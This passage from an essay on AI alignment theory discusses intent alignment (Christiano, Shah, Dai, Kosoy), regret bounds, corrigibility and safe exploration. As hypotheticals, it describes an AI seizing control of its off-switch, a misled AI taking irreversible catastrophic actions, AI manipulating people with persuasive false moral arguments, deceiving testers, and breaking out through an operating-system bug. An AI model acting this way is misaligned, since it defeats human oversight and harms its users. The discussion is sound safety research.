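If the cost function is wrong, the agent may stay within its budget and still do serious harm. In the race-car task, touching a tyre is costed in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch costs almost nothing. That is sensible for tyres, but it would not be if the obstacle were a child. If the designers forgot to include lava in the cost function, driving onto it would cost nothing, and the check would allow it as long as the model could predict the car's movements there. The agent can learn costs from experience and add a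 margin for uncertainty, but, like Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, it depends on someone recording the harm.

The fallback only needs to be safe when started from the states where it may take over. If the model correctly predicts that braking fails on ice, the check keeps the car off the ice. But if the model wrongly predicts with high confidence that braking works there, the car may drive onto the ice and switch to a fallback that can't stop it. An ensemble doesn't rule this out, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction.

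The fallback itself may exceed the budget in the first episode if the real world differs from the simulator by more than the designers assumed. In that case, switching to it gives no protection, and the agent has no human mentor to turn to instead.

If the fallback stays within the budget but incurs higher costs than the best safe policy, the agent may never learn that policy. According to Wendl and colleagues, the agent then converges to the best policy from which the fallback could still take over without exceeding the budget. For example, a race car might drive more slowly than necessary because its fallback needs a long distance to brake.

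## Is an agent that means well safe?

A race car that is trying to reach its goal without crashing may still drive onto ice because its model wrongly predicts that the brakes will work there. Researchers disagree about how much such failures matter compared with those of an AI that is trying to do something nobody wanted. If good intentions provide most of the safety, work on priors, fallbacks and queries can wait until people know how to build an AI that means well. Otherwise, such an AI may do irreversible damage before anyone does that work.

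### Trying to do what someone wants

In April 2018, Christiano proposed the condition he later called intent alignment, which is that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to help. An AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. Learning the operator's real preference would make it a better assistant but no more aligned, because the definition concerns only its motives.

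An agent that wants what the operator wants might want whatever that turns out to be, or it might want the particular things the operator wants, such as oranges. Christiano means the first, so an agent that pursues an intended reward it is unsure of seems to meet his definition, even if its guesses about that reward are poor. By "wants" he also means something more considered than the operator's latest instruction. If the owners tell the household robot to clear the attic, having forgotten that their family letters are up there, they don't want it, in Christiano's sense, to throw the letters away. He counts working out exactly what "want" means in this sense as part of the alignment problem.

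### Why motivation might come first

Shah saw Christiano's definition as a new way to divide up the work. Researchers had usually split the problem into defining the behaviour they want and finding a way to obtain it. With this definition, they could instead split it into getting an AI to try to help and making it competent enough to succeed. Shah thought the first part, motivation, was the urgent one.

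His main reason was that mistakes made by an AI that is trying to help are much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He allowed that they could, for example if the AI built a successor that didn't mean well. He also expected small errors in an AI's motives to matter less than small errors in a definition of good behaviour, which strong optimisation can turn into a terrible outcome. Slightly wrong motives may do less harm because an AI that mostly accepts correction lets people fix the remaining errors.

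Shah could also imagine a person who was trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best behaviour for his goals. So people already seem to solve the motivation problem, but nobody has solved the other two. He added that years of modelling AI systems as expected utility maximisers had produced many negative results and few positive ones.

Shah admitted that his own split was imprecise, whereas the older one can use the mathematics of expected utility. He later suggested that assistance games formalise intent alignment in a toy setting. An AI that is trying to help someone should keep track of what it doesn't know about their wishes and try to find out. Shah hoped to get this behaviour without the assumptions that assistance games make. But in the off-switch game, a robot with perfect motives still acted without asking when its prior gave too little weight to the harm.

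### Which actions are irreversible?

Shah thought it would be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people understand their values, and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, asked how the AI would know which actions those are. Nobody can undo all the consequences of an action. When we call an action reversible, we mean that we can restore whatever we cared about, so whether an action is reversible depends on a utility function, which is what the AI is unsure of.

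An AI that is only slightly uncertain could avoid every action that looks irreversible and high-impact under any utility function it takes seriously. Dai objects that this fails when the AI is very uncertain, because almost any action could then qualify. His example is someone who might turn out to be a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering. Perhaps such a person ought to spend all their money on stopping the technological progress that leads to space colonisation. Spending it on anything else would then be an irreversible mistake.

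The difficulty grows quickly with the number of utility functions the AI takes seriously. Suppose each one rules out a given action with probability 0.1, independently of the others. With 20 utility functions, the action has a 12% chance of passing them all. With 100, the chance is about 0.003%. Doing nothing isn't exempt, because it can be irreversible too. If the attic roof leaks, the boxes will rot unless the robot moves them.

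Shah replied that he meant something closer to continuing the status quo than to a precise notion of reversibility. He thought the AI should avoid things that a human wouldn't do and that would seem crazy to a human, or at least get approval first. Most employees have a sense of what they can do on their own and what they should take to their manager, without a theory of impact.

Alex Turner developed a measure of side effects that penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. He reported that the penalty produced the desired behaviour even when he chose those goals at random, so designers needn't know the true utility function. The penalty probably works best against large disasters, because taking over a power station changes an agent's ability to achieve almost any goal, while burning a box of letters affects hardly any. Turner accepted that some complicated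 values might suffer but thought the loss would be negligible by and large, though it might not be negligible to the owners of the letters.

The fallback in Shah's reply doesn't require the AI to know the utility function, but it does require the competence to predict what people would find crazy. That prediction is probably easy for a plan to empty a bank account and harder for a plan unlike anything people have considered. Shah said he didn't know how to deal with kinds of events that people have never encountered.

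### When asking does harm

An AI that recognises a doubtful case still has to ask someone about it. Dai suggested thinking of the human as a badly designed AI, with tangled code, security holes and confused ideas about its own values, which has passed safety tests only on a narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful AI couldn't safely ask such a system about every action it considers. It would have to break each question into smaller ones that the human can handle safely, then infer from the answers what the human would say to the original question. If it does this badly, it may infer the wrong answer or corrupt the person.

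Dai also worries that an AI that sincerely wants to help might give people power faster than their moral judgement can keep up with, or offer them options as hard to resist as an addiction. It might come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. While looking for ways to improve people's lives, it could in effect be searching for situations and arguments that lead them to senseless value judgements.

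In the off-switch game, a robot gains by waiting for the human's decision only if that decision gives it information about whether its proposed action is good for her. If being asked makes her approve whatever the robot proposes, her approval provides no such information. The robot may still believe that it does, and will then faithfully defer to her and carry out harmful actions that she has approved.

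Shah imagined people gradually letting the AI do more on its own, being very risk-averse when they answered its questions, and thinking for a long time before approving any high-impact action. He didn't expect the AI to ask them whether an arbitrary action was good. For many of Dai's other problems, Shah looked to people instead of AI design. He thought a well-motivated AI would help its operators understand their values better if they agreed that they needed to, but he was very pessimistic about building an AI that would do so even if they didn't agree. Dai thought coordination among people would most likely fail, so researchers also had to look for technical solutions.

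Part of this dispute is about how large the risks are. Christiano put the chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 subjective years at more than one in three, and guessed that misalignment would in that case destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value. He thought work on how society's values change was perhaps a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment. Dai considered the danger of a well-motivated AI corrupting human values comparable to that of a badly motivated one, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that time. These are personal estimates, and neither claimed to have resolved the disagreement.

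### Kosoy's objection

Kosoy reviewed Christiano's definition and rejected its separation of motivation from competence. Competence has many dimensions, so an agent can be far better than people at planning and far worse at judging what they want. Such an agent may mean well and still make sophisticated plans with catastrophic results. The case for putting motivation first is most convincing if competence is a single quantity, because then a weak agent that means well can't do much damage and a strong one rarely makes mistakes.

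Her example is a well-meaning AI called Alpha. Alpha comes to believe that it is in a simulation run by another agent, Beta, and that its user would want it to take an irreversible action there. But Alpha is in the real world, where the action is disastrous for the user. Kosoy calls this an acausal attack because Beta never has to send Alpha a message. Beta influences Alpha only because Alpha considers worlds in which Beta exists. The simulation is a malign hypothesis in Alpha's prior, and it makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis until the critical moment.

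As in the off-switch game, Alpha's reason to ask first depends on its prior. If the simulation has a much shorter program than the real world, Alpha may be so sure it is in the simulation that asking hardly seems worth the delay, even though its motives are no worse than a less confident agent's.

Kosoy also gave the more ordinary example of an agent that uses inverse reinforcement learning. Such an agent has to assume something about how people choose, and if the assumption is bad enough, the agent may infer an entirely wrong reward function. Is it still trying to do what the user wants, and merely wrong about what that is?

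It can be unclear whether an agent means well. In an extreme case, suppose a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is its reward and β is positive. An agent that gets the sign of β wrong will explain the same choices by the reward −R, because (−β) × (−R) = βR. It then maximizes −R, the opposite of what the person wants. This program can be described either as having a mistaken belief about human choice, as its designers might say, or as hostile, as an onlooker might. Carey's sign error raises the same doubt.

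Kosoy therefore thinks that intent alignment depends on how we interpret an algorithm, not only on the algorithm itself. Where the definition is clear, she considers intent alignment a very weak condition that leaves out the urgent core of the problem.

### Whose intention is it?

Dai had found a similar ambiguity in a system with two parts. One imitates a human who wants to help, and the other is a superintelligent oracle that answers questions. The imitation isn't careful enough and asks an unsafe question, which sets the oracle working towards something harmful. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the result. Dai pointed out that once the oracle starts this work, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what the operator wants.

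Christiano answered that the oracle isn't aligned when it gets such questions, and the combined system isn't aligned in situations where the human would ask them. This is reasonable, but it makes alignment depend on the situation as well as the system. The system might pass every test of its intentions and become misaligned later, when its own incompetence leads it to ask the wrong question. Keeping it aligned would require knowing beforehand which questions are unsafe, which Shah had counted as competence.

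The older split is also hard to apply to such cases. Shah couldn't say whether the oracle's failure was one of definition or of optimisation. Christiano doubted that even AIXI is trying to do just one thing, since it can put considerable effort into ends other than reward. He also thought the AI systems people actually build would quite likely fall outside the older framework.

### How likely is Alpha?

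Shah agreed that a well-meaning agent could in theory carry out a sophisticated and catastrophic plan, but he thought this would be quite surprising, especially if its designers had aimed for an AI that accepts correction. An Alpha that foresees its user's refusal and acts anyway isn't accepting correction, and Shah doubted that anyone could still call it intent-aligned.

Kosoy replied that Alpha may be unable to predict a refusal, because the user would say yes in the world Alpha believes in. Or the real user may say yes because someone is manipulating them, while Alpha's belief in a simulation has weakened its defences against manipulation. If Alpha must also be corrigible, then good intentions are not enough, and Kosoy found it unclear what being corrigible means.

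Her 2019 paper suggests a way to make Alpha safer without changing its goal. The agent in that paper delegates whenever, under some hypothesis it hasn't discarded, the advisor would never take the proposed action. With this rule, Alpha would delegate even if it thought it was a thousand times as likely to be in the simulation as in the real world, as long as its threshold for discarding hypotheses was low enough to keep the real world under consideration.

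Shah also asked why anyone should expect such cases. He suggested that the first very capable AI systems might not think about simulations at all, and that it might be impossible to construct a hypothesis convincing enough to mislead them. He saw no argument that an AI was more likely to be misled in this way than to pursue a goal that people don't share. He imagined Kosoy replying, with purely illustrative numbers, that intent alignment might lower the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 3%, while her approach would lower it to 1%. He answered that researchers could solve intent alignment first and then deal with the remaining risk.

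Kosoy responded that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if the harm is great and a solution may take longer than the time available. She had also used Alpha to show that intent alignment is hard to define, even informally, and that point doesn't depend on how likely the example is.

### A regret bound instead of an intention

Kosoy would define safety by what the agent does. The designers state a criterion that a safe agent would satisfy, usually a bound on its regret, and then prove that some algorithm satisfies it. They don't have to determine whether the agent meant well when it made an error.

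One of her later criteria, from 2021, is the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI helping someone with a task should be no more likely to fail than that person would be alone. In her scheme for meeting it, a human and an AI share one keyboard. At each step, the human reports her estimated chances of succeeding or failing within the next hour, day or month without further help. The AI learns to predict what the human would type and how she would later judge the result. It then either types something itself or lets her continue.

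The AI might draw five courses of action at random from those she could take in the next hour, and choose the most promising. It doesn't search for the best plan overall, because the plan it rates highest might be one that she would almost never follow and that leads into a trap. If her own chance of entering a trap in that hour is at most 1%, the chance that any of the five leads to one is at most about 5%. The AI takes over only when it can show that the expected gain outweighs this extra danger.

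A reader objected that the scheme still needs a human with well-calibrated estimates of success. Kosoy agreed that it makes demands on the human, and explained that she starts from strong assumptions and weakens them one at a time, so this scheme requires less of the human at the keyboard than her earlier schemes required of their advisors. The guarantee also covers only what the AI sends through its intended output. Because an AI might break out through a bug in the operating system, Kosoy has suggested running it under encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it, although this is extremely slow.

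### Does low regret make an agent corrigible?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts one argument for this approach in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. The argument is that, with the right objective, an AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly, so proving that the AI scores well also proves that it won't seize the switch. Byrnes couldn't point to a particular flaw, but the argument seemed too easy to him.

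The inference is valid within limits. If the AI's regret from the start is at most r, and seizing the switch loses ℓ, both measured as shares of the maximum attainable reward, then the probability that the AI seizes the switch is at most r/ℓ. When r is 0.01 and ℓ is 1, that probability is at most 1%. But when ℓ is only 0.005, the bound is 2, so the AI could seize the switch every time without violating it. The designers must therefore choose an objective that makes the loss large, which brings back the danger Shah saw in the older split, that a definition could be slightly wrong.

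Byrnes mainly doubts whether anyone can prove the bound for a sufficiently capable AI. When a Bayesian agent of the kind Kosoy studies updates its weights, the process isn't trying to achieve anything, so it seems that an unwanted goal couldn't arise there. But he suspects that such methods will never come close to human ability in the ways that matter.

Byrnes gives the example of a person about to type a new idea in a blog post about AI safety. To predict how the idea will turn out, the AI must already have had the same idea and worked through its consequences. He thinks this requires an active search for useful concepts, in which some thoughts are rewarded and others are not. An AI that searches like this is trying to understand something, and controlling its off-switch would help it continue. So he thinks the danger arises while the AI is building its prior, before it starts to use that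 prior safely. He expects that any proof of a regret bound for such an AI would have to address these dangers explicitly, and he considers building a really good prior almost as hard as solving the whole safety problem.

Kosoy's claim that every reasonable learning algorithm has vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because the claim is that a suitable prior exists, while Byrnes is asking what happens inside the algorithm before it has learned. Still, Byrnes's view rests on a conjecture about what intelligence requires. He supports it with the two most capable kinds of learner we know of, saying that brains certainly learn by seeking goals and deep neural networks might.

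### Exploration that the agent didn't choose

Even if an agent's goal is exactly right, training may make it do things it wouldn't do if it were only pursuing that goal. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, uses terms from Shah to distinguish two kinds of exploration in systems that learn in episodes. In exploration within an episode, the agent gathers information it can use before the episode ends. In exploration across episodes, the agent tries things so that the training algorithm can improve its later behaviour, even though this often reduces its reward in the current episode.

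An agent that pursues reward develops the first kind of exploration on its own. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota. A monster's health varied between training games, so the system learned to check it. Asking the owners about the attic before clearing it would be the same kind of exploration. Designers usually have to add the second kind on purpose, for instance by making the agent act at random 1% of the time. A household robot trained this way takes these random actions even if its intentions are good.

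Hubinger thinks most work on safe exploration tries to make this second kind less harmful. Shah said the field uses the term to mean avoiding accidental mistakes. Hubinger found that definition unclear because it doesn't say by whose standards something is an accident. If the standards are the agent's own, a mistake is a lack of capability that a more capable agent would fix, but almost any failure of an AI system could be a mistake by the engineer's standards.

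An agent that has acquired a goal in training explores only as far as this helps it achieve that goal. It has no reason to collect evidence that the goal is wrong, so it may become more capable without its goal getting any closer to the one its designers intended. An agent in an assistance game does have a reason to collect such evidence, because learning what the person wants is part of its goal. But it can learn only those wishes to which its prior gives some weight.

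A researcher who had worked on Safety Gym, a set of test environments for safe exploration, expected the boundary between episodes to become obsolete, since people learn without one. The researcher also expected the two kinds of exploration to merge. Hubinger agreed, but worried that an agent would still explore only as far as its current goal required. One commenter replied that it would still matter whether training rewards the agent for a given piece of exploration. Another suggested treating all the episodes as one long decision process and measuring total regret. If a catastrophe can dominate that total, a learner with low regret has to explore safely. This is close to Kosoy's position, and it covers random exploration as well as deliberate choices.

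### Misdirected competence

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) classifies harms by their source rather than by motive. It distinguishes harms from misdirected competence, which come from systems that are highly capable at something, from harms from incompetence, where a system does something badly. An AI takeover would be a case of misdirected competence, while predictive policing that reproduces biases in its training data is a case of incompetence.

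Jha and colleagues argue that reducing one kind of harm may increase another. Making language models state fewer falsehoods reduces harm from misinformation, but also makes the models more capable. A model that understands its own situation better may make fewer foolish mistakes, but also be better at deceiving its testers. The argument is conceptual, and they leave it to later experiments to measure how often such trade-offs occur.

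Alpha doesn't fit neatly on either side. It plans very competently, but its planning is misdirected because it judges poorly which world it is in. It would be safer if its judgement improved but more dangerous if its planning did. This supports Kosoy's claim that competence isn't a single scale. It is also a reason not to leave competence until later as a single task, because developers may improve planning long before judgement.

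### What each side has to assume

Shah's view that motivation is the urgent part depends on well-meaning agents making mostly small or correctable mistakes. To avoid the other mistakes, an agent must notice when a plan is strange enough to need approval, and the person it asks must be able to judge the plan. Shah's view doesn't require intent alignment to be sufficient in every conceivable case, so a single example like Alpha can't refute it. But evidence that capable, well-meaning agents often make large mistakes would count heavily against it.

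Dai's objection holds only if human judgement becomes unreliable when people face the kinds of questions and choices that a powerful AI would produce, and if people are unlikely to notice this and slow down in time.

Kosoy needs an objective for which a high score rules out catastrophe, and a prior that gives enough weight to the truth. She also needs algorithms that are both capable and simple enough to prove things about. Byrnes thinks no algorithm is likely to be both unless researchers first solve the problem of unwanted goals directly. If he is right, Kosoy's criterion may still be a good description of a safe agent, but it wouldn't be a guide to building one.

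Shah's plan to solve intent alignment first and improve the prior afterwards also depends on the first powerful, well-meaning agents not entering a trap before their designers reach the second step.
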